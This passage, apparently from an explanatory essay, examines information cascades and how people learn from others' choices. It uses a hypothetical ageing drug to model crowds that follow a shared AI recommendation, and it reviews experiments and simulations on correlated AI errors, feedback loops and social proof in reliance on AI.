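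The model requires unbounded signals, meaning that some people might have nearly conclusive evidence. A large number of people with fairly good evidence is not enough. With the ageing drug, nearly conclusive evidence could come much sooner about harm than about benefit, so a crowd that wrongly favours the drug is more likely to abandon it because of a hidden danger than because of a missing benefit.

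Even with unbounded signals, wrong choices can continue for a very long time. In *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026) call learning efficient if the *expected* number of wrong choices is finite. This is a stricter condition than the number being finite in every case, because some runs of wrong choices can last so long that the average is infinite even though every run ends.

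Whether learning is efficient depends on how common very strong private evidence is. Suppose each person estimates the probability that the drug works from their private evidence alone, and the proportion of people whose estimate is below a small number x is roughly proportional to x^α. If α is 1, about one person in a hundred has an estimate below 1%. If α is 2, the proportion is closer to one in ten thousand. Earlier work had shown that learning is efficient when α is below 1 and inefficient when it is 1 or more.

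Brandl and colleagues asked whether a well-meaning planner could fix the inefficient cases. The planner sees every choice, decides what to reveal to each new person, and may offer to pay them for choosing one option. They proved that when α is 1 or more, no way of revealing or withholding past choices makes learning efficient. Payments can make it efficient only if the planner offers infinitely many people amounts that approach the full value of a correct choice, which requires an infinite budget.

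Giving people good information makes their choices less informative to others, because they rely on what they were told. If the planner tells someone that the drug almost certainly works, she will probably choose well, but her choice will reveal hardly anything about her own evidence. If he tells her less, her choice reveals more but is more likely to be wrong.

A second theorem softens this result. When the crowd is very confident, and only then, the planner can offer to pay people who go against it. Few people have strong enough evidence against the crowd to accept, so the total he expects to pay can be as small as he likes, even though the total he offers is infinite. The theorems also concern an endless line of people and don't rule out more modest improvements. In one of the paper's examples, hiding the first person's choice from the second reduces the chance of a wrong herd from about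 33% to about 26%.

### Do people copy when they should?

The first laboratory test of the cascade model was *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, by Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997). The experimenters picked one of two urns at random. One held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held one "a" and two "b". Participants took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and announce which urn they thought it came from, and each earned money for a correct guess. A single draw pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time, so the formula above gives a 20% chance that a cascade is wrong.

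Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses were lopsided enough to justify one. People announced guesses that contradicted the ball they had just drawn, and some cascades settled on the wrong answer. No cascade formed in the other 15 rounds, which suggests that people copy less reliably than the model assumes.

*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled data from thirteen experiments on this kind of game. It estimated from the results themselves when copying would have earned players more, which allows for earlier players' mistakes. When players would have done better to follow others than their own signal, most still followed their own signal, and players earned only 53% of what they could have, barely better than guessing. The average player went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although anything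 above even odds should have been enough.

People are probably better at this than those figures suggest. In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on Weizsäcker's paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) pointed out that his estimates of when copying was the better choice relied partly on how often the signals happened to be right in the data. The experimenters had told players the true accuracy, so a player could make the best choice and still be marked wrong. Using the true values and a set of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people that largely overlapped with Weizsäcker's, they found that players copied 60% of the time when they should have, compared with his estimate of 44%. Players also earned 87% of what was possible, and they followed their own signal 92% of the time when they should have.

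The bias towards one's own signal is much smaller after the correction, but it remains. The same researchers ran a single large experiment with almost 20,000 decisions and found hardly any bias.

An onlooker can learn more from people's choices when some are reluctant to copy. Suppose the drug is two choices ahead, everyone with a favourable impression takes it, and people with an unfavourable impression copy the crowd only 60% of the time. The next person takes the drug with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 88% if it works, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72% if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.22, compared with 1 if everyone copied, so each new choice to take the drug is still weak evidence that it works. Anyone who declines reveals an unfavourable impression.

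### Can copying help when it adds no information?

In the cascade model, copying makes a crowd less informative, but *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) found a situation in which copying helps. The 606 participants played in groups, most with eight members. Over twenty rounds, each group guessed the main colour in an urn that held six balls of one colour and four of the other. Everyone received a new private draw in each round.

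In one version of the experiment, participants saw every draw the group had made. In another, they also saw everyone's earlier guesses. A perfect reasoner would have ignored the guesses, because they added no information about the urn beyond the draws participants could already see. But participants who saw the guesses were right about 5% more often.

The participants seem to have benefited from each other's arithmetic. When one colour was far ahead, they paid little attention to others' guesses. When the count was close, they made more mistakes and relied on others more. In those cases, they were right 79% of the time if they could see others' guesses and 73% if they couldn't. A scientist who reads the same data on the ageing drug as her colleagues may help the reader in the same way, since she might have read it more carefully. This works only if people can interpret the data at least roughly.

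In other versions, participants saw either their own draws alone or their own draws and other people's guesses. Those who saw the guesses did better. But groups of eight did no better than groups of four when members could see each other's guesses but not each other's draws. When they could see both, the larger groups did clearly better.

### Counting copies as evidence

To learn from a crowd, people have to notice which members were copying, and they are often bad at this. In 2019 the economists Enke and Zimmermann documented correlation neglect, a tendency to treat related pieces of information as if they were independent.

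An experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), which Agranov and colleagues describe, shows how much harm this can do. Four people chose at the same time in each period, after seeing the choices from earlier periods. To see why this is difficult, suppose everyone announces a number for the total evidence so far. The first four people each announce their own evidence. Each of the next four adds the first group's total to their own evidence, so the second group's announcements contain the first group's evidence four times. Someone in the third group should add up the second group's numbers and then subtract the first group's total three times, so that it counts only once.

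Hardly anyone in the experiment made this kind of correction. Participants used other people's choices so poorly that they would have done much better using only their own private information.

The same mistake in the drug example makes people far too confident. Suppose the first ten people all take the drug. Only the first two choices were informative, so the probability that it works is about 84%. Someone who thinks all ten followed their own impressions adds 0.85 to the log-odds ten times and gets more than 99.9%. This person and someone who reasons correctly would both take the drug, so their behaviour differs only once contrary evidence appears. A single contrary report that is right 70% of the time can break a cascade of people who reason correctly, but the overconfident person would need ten such reports, all independent, to return to even odds. Real cascades may therefore be much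 less fragile than the model predicts.

People copy too little in one set of experiments and give crowds too much weight in another. Both can happen if a person gives each choice too little weight but counts too many of them. For example, someone might give every earlier choice a weight of 0.25, well below the 0.85 for their own impression, but treat all the choices as independent. When the drug is two choices ahead, the earlier choices add up to only 0.50, so this person follows their own impression and copies too little. When it is twenty ahead, the choices add up to 5, and the person is over 99% sure that the drug works.

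If everyone followed this rule, people would keep using their own impressions until one option was four choices ahead. The crowd would then be wrong 3.3% of the time, compared with 15.5% in the standard model, because more people would have revealed what they thought. But people in a large crowd would still be overconfident and too slow to change their minds when they were wrong.

Some theoretical work supports the idea that a little stubbornness helps. Brandl and colleagues discuss a model in which people slightly underestimate how likely others are to have very strong evidence. These people rely more on their own signals, and learning becomes efficient in cases where accurate estimates would make it inefficient.

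### Kidneys that other patients refused

Juanjuan Zhang (2010), in *The Sound of Silence*, found observational learning among American patients waiting for a kidney transplant. Each donated kidney is offered to one patient after another on the waiting list until someone accepts it. A patient far down the list therefore knows that everyone ahead has turned the kidney down, but doesn't know why. They may have doubted its quality, or it may have been a poor match for them.

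Zhang built a statistical model of these decisions and found that patients took earlier refusals of a kidney as a sign of poor quality and were more likely to refuse it themselves. Each refusal then counted against the kidney for the next patient, so usable kidneys went to waste during a severe shortage.

This evidence is less direct than a laboratory experiment, because Zhang had to infer what patients had learned from each other from the pattern of their choices. Each refusal also takes time, during which the kidney deteriorates, so the model has to separate the effect of a patient's suspicion from the effect of a real decline in quality. But the stakes were far higher than in any laboratory, and copying still led to waste.

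In Zhang's simulations, patients made better use of the kidneys when they learned why earlier patients had refused them. For example, a patient who knew that the last three people had refused a kidney because it was a poor match for them would have no reason to take their refusals as a sign that the kidney was bad.

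## What do other people's choices show if they all asked the same AI?

People's reasons matter as much with the ageing drug as with the kidneys, and the most common reason for taking the drug may be that an AI recommended it. If they all asked the same AI, their choices may provide no more evidence than a single answer from that AI, however many people take the drug.

To study this problem, Lu and colleagues modeled people judging a news story one after another. Each person sees the AI's verdict and all earlier judgments. The model is otherwise the standard cascade model, so any change in the crowd's behavior comes from the shared verdict.

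Applying the model to the drug requires several assumptions. People must take the drug whenever they think it more likely than not to work, and onlookers must be able to see who declined as well as who accepted. Everyone must get the same answer from the AI. That is true of a label on a news story, but a chatbot replies to each person separately and may give a more hopeful answer when the question is phrased hopefully. The AI's mistakes must be unintentional, and people's impressions must be independent of those mistakes and of each other. Everyone must also know how accurate the AI is. A platform can check its old labels against the facts, but the 85% figure in the drug example would have to come from the AI's record on other questions.

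### The Gateway condition

Suppose the AI recommends the drug and Anna chooses first. If her own impression is unfavourable, her total is still 1.73 − 0.85 = 0.88, so she takes the drug whatever her impression.

Ben knows this, so he learns nothing about Anna's impression from her choice. Like Anna, he has only the AI's answer and his own impression to go on, so he takes the drug too, as does everyone after him. None of them reveals what they think, whereas the first two people do in a cascade without an AI.

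If the AI is right with probability α and each person's impression is right with probability q, Anna follows the AI regardless of her impression when

ln(α / (1 − α)) ≥ ln(q / (1 − q)),

which is the same as α ≥ q. Lu and colleagues call this comparison the Gateway. (If α and q are equal, an unfavourable impression exactly cancels the AI's answer, and the result depends on their rule that people in this position side with the public evidence.) The AI needs only a slight advantage. With people who are right 70% of the time, an AI that is right 71% of the time takes over the crowd as completely as one that is right 99% of the time.

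This calculation starts everyone at even odds, which is optimistic for a longevity drug. If people begin by thinking that only one such drug in five works, their log-odds start at −1.39. The AI's recommendation raises them to 0.35, which an unfavourable impression outweighs. Anna would then take the drug only if her own impression was favourable, so her choice would reveal it. Under Lu and colleagues' formula for unequal starting odds, the AI would have to be right about 90% of the time before these sceptics would follow its recommendation regardless of their own impressions. When sceptical people take a drug on an AI's advice, their choices are therefore slightly better evidence than the same choices by people who started with no opinion.

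### A hundred people, one answer

The reader now sees a hundred people take the drug. If she thinks they all followed their own impressions, she adds 0.85 a hundred times and gets 85, or odds of more than 10³⁶ to 1. If she knows that they all followed an AI that is right 85% of the time, she can infer only that it recommended the drug. She adds 1.73, which raises her belief from 50% to 85%. If she had already asked the AI herself, she adds nothing.

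The naive total overtakes the correct total at the third person and then grows by 0.85 with each new follower, while the correct total does not change. Lu and colleagues show that the naive total grows at the same rate with a weaker AI, one below the Gateway. With that AI, the crowd's choices do reflect a few private impressions, but only those of the people who chose before a cascade began.

Real people do make this mistake, at least with small crowds. *The Illusion of Consensus*, by Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), reports four experiments in which people were equally confident in a conclusion whether the agreement behind it came from several independent sources or from one source cited repeatedly. Later studies had mixed results. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) thought three or four repetitions might be too few to make people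 suspicious, so they showed participants up to ten mock social media posts in favour of genetically modified crops. Some participants saw the same expert cited in every post, and others saw a different expert cited in each.

Confidence rose about equally in both groups over the first few posts. It then levelled off among those who kept seeing the same expert, but kept rising among those who saw new ones. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, gave a similar pattern. So people do eventually discount repetition if they can see that it comes from the same source. But these participants could read the expert's name on every post, whereas an observer can't tell which AI someone asked before buying a pill.

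### When should a crowd follow the AI?

Following the AI may be a bad policy for the crowd even though it is each person's best choice. If everyone follows the AI, their own impressions can't overturn its answers, so the crowd keeps every correct answer but never corrects a wrong one.

A crowd that treats the AI as a weak hint, worth less than one person's impression, behaves differently. If Anna's impression agrees with the hint, the two together outweigh any single impression, and a cascade begins in the AI's favour. If she disagrees, the balance tips slightly against the AI. Ben can then start a cascade against it by disagreeing as well, or bring the balance back to where it started by agreeing. Let s be the probability that a person's impression agrees with the AI, and x the probability that the crowd ends up on the AI's side. Then

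x = s + (1 − s)s·x, so x = s / (1 − s + s²).

When the AI is right, s is 0.7 and x is 89%. When the AI is wrong, s is 0.3 and x is 38%, so the crowd corrects the mistake 62% of the time. The AI's accuracy does not appear in the formula because it affects how often the crowd starts from a correct hint, not what the crowd does with the hint.

| | Crowd is right when the AI is right | Crowd is right when the AI is wrong | Overall, if the AI is right 75% of the time | If 85% | If 95% |
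|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the AI | 100% | 0% | 75% | 85.0% | 95% |
| The AI is a weak hint | 89% | 62% | 82% | 84.6% | 87% |

The crowd gains 11 percentage points by following the AI when the AI is right and loses 62 when it is wrong. Following therefore helps on average only if the AI is more than 84.5% accurate, or right about 5.4 times as often as it is wrong. Two people who reach the same view separately also have an 84.5% chance of being right. The AI in the drug example is only slightly more accurate than that, so the crowd gains less than half a percentage point by following it.

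If following a wrong answer does more harm than overturning a correct one, the AI has to be right more often to be worth following. It has to be right 91.6% of the time if the harm is twice as great, and 98.2% if it is ten times as great. A high ratio seems reasonable for a mistake that could go unnoticed for twenty years. There is more reason to follow a more accurate AI, but the trade-off between the two mistakes remains as long as everyone gets the same answer.

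Whether people follow an AI depends on how accurate they believe it is. In one of Lu and colleagues' simulations, people are right 70% of the time and the AI only 55%. The crowd is right about 77% of the time if people know the AI is weaker than they are, but only 55% of the time if they believe it is better, because then they all follow it. Underrating a good AI does less harm, because people only lose some of its information. A unanimous crowd is therefore evidence that people trust the AI, and they may trust it for bad reasons.

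### What people did with a shared AI verdict

Lu and colleagues tested the model on data from an earlier experiment with a similar set-up. In each of its 480 sequences, 11 people judged the same news story in turn. Each person recorded a first verdict, saw what earlier participants had decided, and then gave a final verdict that later participants could see. A third of the sequences had no AI. In another third, people saw the AI's verdict before forming their own, and in the rest they saw it afterwards. The AI judged about 75% of the stories correctly. People judging alone were right about 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

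With those accuracies, one AI verdict provides as much evidence as about 18 private impressions, so people who knew the figures and reasoned correctly would have followed it every time. But the first person in a sequence agreed with the AI only about 65% of the time. All eleven people agreed with it in only 4% of the sequences where its verdict came first and 12% of those where it came later.

The AI still influenced the outcome. Without an AI, the majority reached the correct verdict in about 54% of sequences. With one, the figure was 71% when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, it was 33% if people had seen the AI's verdict first and 38% if they had seen it later.

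Lu and colleagues estimated from the choices how much weight people gave to each kind of evidence. On average, people gave the AI's verdict about half the weight of their own impression, but as much weight as three or four earlier participants' judgments, or six if they had seen the verdict before forming a view. Participants differed widely. About 46% relied mainly on their own impressions, about 20% gave the AI enough weight to follow it outright, and the remaining third didn't fit clearly into either group.

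A crowd like this one can end up following the AI even though most of its members resist it at first. By the estimated weights, the AI's answer counts for 0.49 as much as a person's own impression, and each earlier judgment counts for about 0.15 as much. Someone with an unfavourable impression of the drug would therefore decline it if only the AI's answer weighed against her impression. But she would probably take it once the people who had taken it outnumbered those who had declined by four, because the AI's answer and those four extra choices would together count for 1.09 times as much as her impression. Some of those four may have followed the AI outright, so by counting their choices she would be counting its answer again.

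The experiment is only a rough guide to how people would choose in the ageing drug case, because they knew almost nothing about the stories and might trust their own judgment more, or less, on a question of health. The data also conflict with one of the model's assumptions. Agreement with the AI ranged from 12% for one story to 100% for another, and about a third of the sequences settled against the AI whether or not it was right. This is probably because some stories struck most people the same way, so their impressions were not independent.

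Impressions of the drug could overlap too, because most people remember the same failed miracle cures. They may also overlap with the AI's answer, since someone who has read about the drug's effects in mice may be relying on an article the AI also learned from. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats ignoring this overlap as correlation neglect, which makes a person too confident whenever she and the AI agree.

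If people tend to make the same mistakes without help, shared advice can make their mistakes less alike. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports this effect in an experiment on diagnosing cancer. People working without an AI were right 67.8% of the time on average, and a majority vote raised that only to 70.5%. With an AI's help during the task, individuals were right 75.5% of the time and the majority 82.6%. The vote gained more because the helped participants had fewer errors in common. This benefit probably depends on people continuing to judge for themselves, because if they had all simply followed the AI, a majority vote would have been no more accurate than any one of them.

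### What if only some people use the AI?

A crowd of strangers usually includes people who asked the AI and people who didn't. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) models such a crowd. Each new person uses the AI with some fixed probability and otherwise relies on a private impression. Everyone sees what earlier people chose, but not which of them used the AI.

The hidden AI users repeat one another, so runs of identical choices form more easily. But people who know that a run may be partly repetition trust it less, and may rely on their own impressions for longer.

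When the AI is less accurate than people's own impressions, its users soon start copying the crowd, and nobody can ever work out what it told them. If more than half the crowd uses such an AI, wrong cascades are more likely than they would be without it. With fewer users, the result depends on what people do when their evidence is exactly balanced, and a small number of AI users can make wrong cascades less likely.

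When the AI is more accurate, people's choices eventually reveal its answer. Suppose many people in a row have taken the drug, but the AI advises against it. People who rely on private impressions copy those before them, but eventually an AI user declines. Everyone can infer that only the AI's answer could have made someone break away, so they all learn what it was. If people's impressions are right 70% of the time, the AI's answer outweighs two impressions, and so decides the outcome, when the AI is right more than 84.5% of the time. Above that threshold, the crowd is wrong exactly as often as the AI. The proportion of people who use the AI affects only how quickly its answer becomes known, so the whole crowd ends up following that answer even if only one person in ten has asked for it.

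Wang's most surprising result is that a more accurate AI can make a wrong cascade more likely. In his example, 10% of people use the AI. As its accuracy passes 84.5%, the probability of a wrong cascade jumps by 3.8 percentage points, from about 11.7% to 15.5%. Just below that accuracy, people still use their own impressions after the AI's answer comes out and correct some of its mistakes, but just above it they stop using them. The crowd doesn't do as well again until the AI is right about 88% of the time. The probability also jumps by 2.9 points at a lower accuracy.

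The AI in the drug example falls in this gap. It is right 85% of the time, so the crowd is wrong 15% of the time. If the AI were right 84% of the time, the crowd would be wrong only about 12% of the time. Jumps this sharp depend on everyone's impressions being equally accurate and on the AI answering only yes or no. In Lu and colleagues' model, a similar jump at the Gateway smooths out if the AI gives a graded score. But the cause of the jump should remain in a more realistic crowd, because people who trust an adviser more contribute less of their own evidence.

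### Does it help if people asked different AIs?

People who consult different AIs may still get answers with the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured this for ten AI models that judged which of two responses was better. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so agreement among all ten was only as strong evidence as agreement among 3.5 independent judges. Two models that differed only in a random setting during training made more similar errors than two different models did, so the choice of model makes some difference.

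The overlap may be larger in forecasting, which is closer to the drug example. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to three older models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula for correlated experts, the three together would be worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

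That figure probably exaggerates the problem. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who knew nothing and always said roughly 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors, because both would be too low whenever the event happened and too high whenever it didn't. The correlation of 0.21 comes from a cleaner measure, but on a different kind of question.

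Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. He checked whether, on 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the forecasting crowd had moved towards what the models would later predict. It had, but the movement disappeared once he allowed for the crowd also moving towards the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them, whereas people choosing a longevity drug have more reason to copy an AI.

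### When the AI learns from the people it advised

An AI's advice influences people's choices, but those choices can also influence what later versions of the AI say. Companies train new versions of their models on text that people write, and people who take a drug on an AI's advice will write about it. A reader who asks a newer version about the drug may think she is getting a second opinion when the answer is partly based on the earlier version's advice.

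*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this loop. Each person starts with one private estimate and repeatedly adjusts it towards a mixture of other people's beliefs and the AI's output. The AI's output in turn moves towards a weighted average of people's beliefs, and no new evidence arrives. Everyone eventually agrees, and the test is how close the agreed belief comes to the plain average of the original estimates, which is the best use of what people knew.

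When people mostly talk within their own groups and one group is larger, its members' estimates get more than their fair share of influence, even without an AI. An AI that updates quickly learns these lopsided beliefs and feeds them back. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the AI updates fast enough, and its developers don't know exactly how divided society is or who relies on the AI, essentially no weighting of its training data reliably beats having no AI. If it updates slowly, some weightings do beat it reliably.

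Their formulas also show how easily an AI can amplify a majority. Suppose the larger group is twice the size of the smaller one and both rely on the AI equally. The AI makes the agreed belief worse whenever more than 80% of its training weight goes to the larger group, whose fair share would be 67%. Giving extra weight to the smaller group helps only when the division between the groups is moderate.

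In the model, beliefs improve on every topic if each topic has its own AI that learns only from people with first-hand knowledge of it. Replacing these specialised AIs with a single general one makes beliefs worse on at least one topic. For the drug, this favours an AI trained on the work of people who study ageing over one trained on everybody with an opinion about it. This result depends on each group relying most on the AI for its own subject, which may not happen when everyone uses the same popular chatbot.

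Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, ask when this kind of loop makes errors grow. Let a be the factor by which reposting and gossip amplify an error in each round, m the share of people's information that comes from AI, and d the share of errors that people catch or forget. The AI partly relearns its own errors from society. If nobody filters its output, their equations imply that errors die out only when

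(1 − d) × [(1 − m)a + m] < 1.

With a = 1.3 and m = 0.3, the part in square brackets is 1.21. If people remove 20% of errors in each round, the product is 0.97 and errors slowly shrink. If they remove only 10%, it is 1.09 and errors grow, however small they were at first.

Nobody has measured these quantities for a real society, and the model leaves out some things that would reduce errors. It tracks only the size of errors, so one person's excessive optimism can never cancel another's excessive doubt. It is also an approximation that works only for beliefs close to the truth, so it can show that errors start to grow but not where they end up. Still, it shows that the ageing drug is a hard case because d could stay close to zero for two decades for the drug's main benefit.

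### Who still adds evidence?

Views that don't depend on the AI's answer are still informative, such as those of people who judged the drug before hearing it. If three such people separately formed favourable impressions, they add 2.54 to the reader's log-odds, more than the AI and its hundred followers combined. Adding the AI's answer raises her belief to almost 99%.

But she has to consider when people chose. In one of Lu and colleagues' simulations, the AI's verdict appears only after some of the crowd has chosen. A strong AI then redirects everyone who comes later, but if more than half the crowd had already chosen, the overall majority still reflects the earlier cascade. A count of everyone who has ever taken the drug could therefore mix people who copied earlier users with people who followed the AI, and few in either group would have relied on their own impressions.

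*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining people with an AI, using ten datasets on tasks such as spotting skin cancer and fake videos. In one, a person heard the AI's advice and then decided. In the other, the person and the AI judged separately, and a second person who hadn't heard from the AI settled any disagreement. Keeping the judgments separate made decisions more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. However, people who judge separately from an AI may still share its blind spots.

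But the second person was a weak check on the AI's mistakes. In the disputed cases, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.34, compared with 2.33 for the independent impressions in the drug example. These were the harder cases, since the first person had already disagreed with the AI. In many of them, the same features had probably misled both the AI and the second person.

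Another group is people who have tested the claim. A scientist might check the AI's reasoning against new data, using a test that is right 80% of the time. Her result is worth 1.39, which is substantial evidence, but the AI's answer, which she has also heard, is worth 1.73. She should therefore take the drug even if her test comes out badly. The Gateway condition applies to her too, and her choice doesn't show her result. The reader would have to ask her what she found.

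A refusal can be more informative than an acceptance. Someone who reasons correctly and trusts the AI's 85% accuracy will decline the drug only if their own evidence against it outweighs the AI's answer. If the reader knew that a scientist had refused for this reason, she should lower her estimate that the AI is right to below 50%. But she can't assume that every refusal has this reason, because in the news experiment about 35% of the people who chose first went against the AI, although their own impressions were almost worthless.

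Testing claims takes work, and people have less reason to do it when an AI gives good answers. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar argue in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026) that a person who works to learn something gains private knowledge and also adds a little to what everyone knows. When people rely on an AI instead, this shared knowledge can shrink. For example, a scientist who asks an AI instead of reading the trial data herself might miss a problem that she would otherwise have reported to her colleagues.

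The last group is people who have seen results. A doctor whose patients have taken the drug for five years has information the AI didn't have when it answered. But like the toxicologist with the safety data, she has learned far more about the drug's harms than about whether it slows ageing.

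## Do people rely on AI because they see others rely on it?

People who follow an AI must trust it, but some may trust it only because others do. Suppose someone doesn't know how often the AI is right about drugs, but starts acting on its advice because everyone they know does. If most people came to trust the AI this way, very few of them ever compared its answers with the truth, so their trust is poor evidence that it is right 85% of the time.

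There is little direct evidence on whether trust in AI spreads from person to person. The few experiments were mostly small and used mazes, stock prices and imaginary office work, not claims that take decades to check.

In an early study, *Why trust an algorithm?* (Alexander, Blinder and Zak, 2018), people solved timed mazes for money and could pay for help from an algorithm they knew was imperfect. Telling them that others had used it raised its use more than telling them how accurate it was. But that comparison depends on the figures participants saw, since a high rate of use might well persuade people more than a mediocre accuracy score. People who used the algorithm after hearing about others' use were more engaged and performed better, while those who used it without any information did worse.

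In the 2024 paper *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information*, 254 people predicted stock prices and chose whether their own forecasts or an algorithm's would determine their bonus. All of them knew how accurate the algorithm had been. Among those told that few earlier participants had used it, 52% chose the algorithm, compared with 65% of those told that many had. Both reports were true because they described different halves of a preliminary survey of 29 people, split by how much they liked dealing with technology. About 36% of one half had used the algorithm, and 71% of the other.

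Following the crowd helped people in this case, because the algorithm's average error was 9%, compared with 19% for people who relied on themselves. But the influence looks too weak to make a small lead in use keep growing. That would require each extra percentage point of visible use to produce more than one point of new use, whereas a 36-point difference in earlier use produced only a 13-point difference in new use. If each new group saw the previous group's rate and responded in proportion, use would settle at about 62% wherever it started. The experiment took place in November 2022, two days before ChatGPT's release, and people may respond differently now.

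*The Effect of Social Information on Reliance and Efficacy in AI-assisted Prediction* (Alsobay, 2024) found no such average effect. In this preregistered experiment, some participants talked to each other and others saw summaries of their peers' decisions. Neither directly changed trust in the algorithm, but both changed how strongly people responded to feedback and to explanations of the algorithm's output. The result may differ because its participants made a series of decisions, which gave them more to go on than other people's behaviour.

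Kitadai and Nakamoto registered *The Conformity Effects of AI-Generated Advice on Individual Choice* (2026), an experiment planned for February 2026 to compare advice from one or several people with advice from one or several AI systems.

### Being wrong in company

People may follow others to avoid blaming themselves later. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked 245 people to imagine being new at a consulting firm. Participants read that either their colleagues or their boss usually asked for advice from either an AI tool or a senior analyst. In the story, the new employee then asked either the same source or the other one, and the client disliked the resulting report. Participants rated their regret from 1 to 5.

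If the employee had used the AI and failed, average regret was lower when others usually used the AI too (3.9) than when they usually asked the analyst (4.3). If the employee had asked the analyst and failed, average regret was about 3.2 in both cases. Whether the others were colleagues or a boss had no significant effect.

Participants only imagined these situations, so the study didn't measure whether they would actually use the AI. Still, it suggests how use could spread without anyone learning anything new. People count possible regret among the harms when they decide whether to take the drug. If each additional user makes failure a little less embarrassing for the next, each person needs less confidence in the drug to take it, and their choice is weaker evidence that it works.

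Social pressure can also make people hide their reliance on AI. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) reports an online experiment in which people disregarded AI advice because they worried about how others would see them, even though no money depended on what others thought, and did worse at the task as a result. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an experiment on moral decisions, people under pressure from other participants answered differently in public than in private. Pressure from an AI was equally effective if the AI gave reasons. If people behave like this with the ageing drug, the reader can't safely estimate how many users followed the AI from how many admit it.

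### Coworkers and coding tools

In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva found that Microsoft engineers were more likely to try Copilot CLI, an AI coding agent, if people around them had recently used it. An engineer's odds of trying it were 54% higher when at least a quarter of the colleagues they exchanged code reviews with had used it in the previous two weeks than when none had. The odds were 82% higher if the engineer's manager had used it in that period.

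Whether an engineer tried the tool was most strongly associated with its use among the wider group of people who shared the same manager's manager. When more than a quarter of that group had used it, the engineer's odds of trying it were 216% higher. For an engineer who would otherwise have had a 10% chance, that means a chance of about 26%.

These figures don't show that engineers copied each other. People in the same part of a company do similar work, so a tool that suits one is likely to suit the others, and a senior manager may have encouraged all of them to try it. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) has a similar problem. Groups of students who used AI more also believed that more of their peers used it, but heavy users may assume that others are like them.

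Once the Microsoft engineers had tried the tool, though, use by the wider group was associated with only 66% higher odds of continuing with it, and use by the manager with 22% higher odds. We would expect this if people try a tool because others use it, then decide from their own experience whether to keep it. A programmer can see within a day whether the code works, but someone who takes the ageing drug because her colleagues do has no comparable way to learn from experience whether she was wrong.

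### A simulated crowd that stops checking

Seeing others accept an AI's answers might also make people less likely to check them. None of these experiments measured that over time, but Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, explored it in a computer simulation. The simulation contains no observations of real people. Its 400 simulated people repeat the following steps 100 times:

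1. Each person receives a task of random difficulty and can solve it alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the AI and check its answer.
2. They compare the options, using their own ability and their current belief about how good the AI is. Checking takes effort but can catch mistakes. They usually choose the option that looks best, with some randomness.
3. They update their belief about the AI. Someone who checked learns how good the answer really was, while someone who accepted it unchecked gets a weaker signal that makes the AI look better than it is.
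4. In some versions, they also learn from their neighbours in a network, or feel drawn to do what their neighbours did.

Over-reliance in the simulation measures how much bad AI output people accept without checking. An answer accepted without checking counts as 1 if it was wrong, 0.5 if it was partly right and 0 if it was correct. Any other choice counts as 0, and the score is the average over all decisions.

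With a poor AI and hard tasks, over-reliance was about 0.30 when people learned only from experience, and including their neighbours' experience made almost no difference. Learning from neighbours brought people's opinions of the AI closer together but did not change the average. If one person trusts the AI too much and another too little, they can each move towards the other without changing their average. Neighbours also use the same AI on similar tasks, so their experiences tend to support the same conclusions about it.

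Biswas then added social proof, which makes accepting an unchecked answer more appealing as more neighbours do it. The simulation multiplies the share of neighbours who accepted unchecked answers in the last round by a number, s, and adds the result to the appeal of doing the same. Suppose a person is equally likely to accept an answer or check it, s is 0.3, and 60% of the neighbours accepted unchecked answers. The appeal of accepting rises by 0.18, which under the simulation's choice rule multiplies the odds of accepting over checking by e^(10 × 0.18), or about 6. If the person accepts, their neighbours become less likely to check in the next round.

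With this influence switched on, over-reliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51, and checking fell from 29% of decisions to less than 1%. The AI was no worse than before, and people had the same abilities.

The result depends on the assumption that people rely on AI more when they see others rely on it, which the experiments have barely tested. Biswas put this social proof into the simulation and chose its strength, so the simulation can show what such an influence would do but not whether real people feel it. The level of over-reliance without any influence from neighbours also depends heavily on the setting, and was only 0.03 with a good AI and easy tasks.

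Learning from neighbours left the average unchanged, with one exception. When people adopted their neighbours' opinions of the AI instead of learning from those neighbours' experiences, well-connected people could shift everyone's trust. Making the best-connected people the most sceptical at the start reduced over-reliance from 0.299 to 0.272.

#### Could a small change tip the whole crowd?

Biswas also analysed a simplified version in which everyone is alike and either accepts the AI's answers or is careful. The share who accept, u, settles where

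u = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(su − c))).

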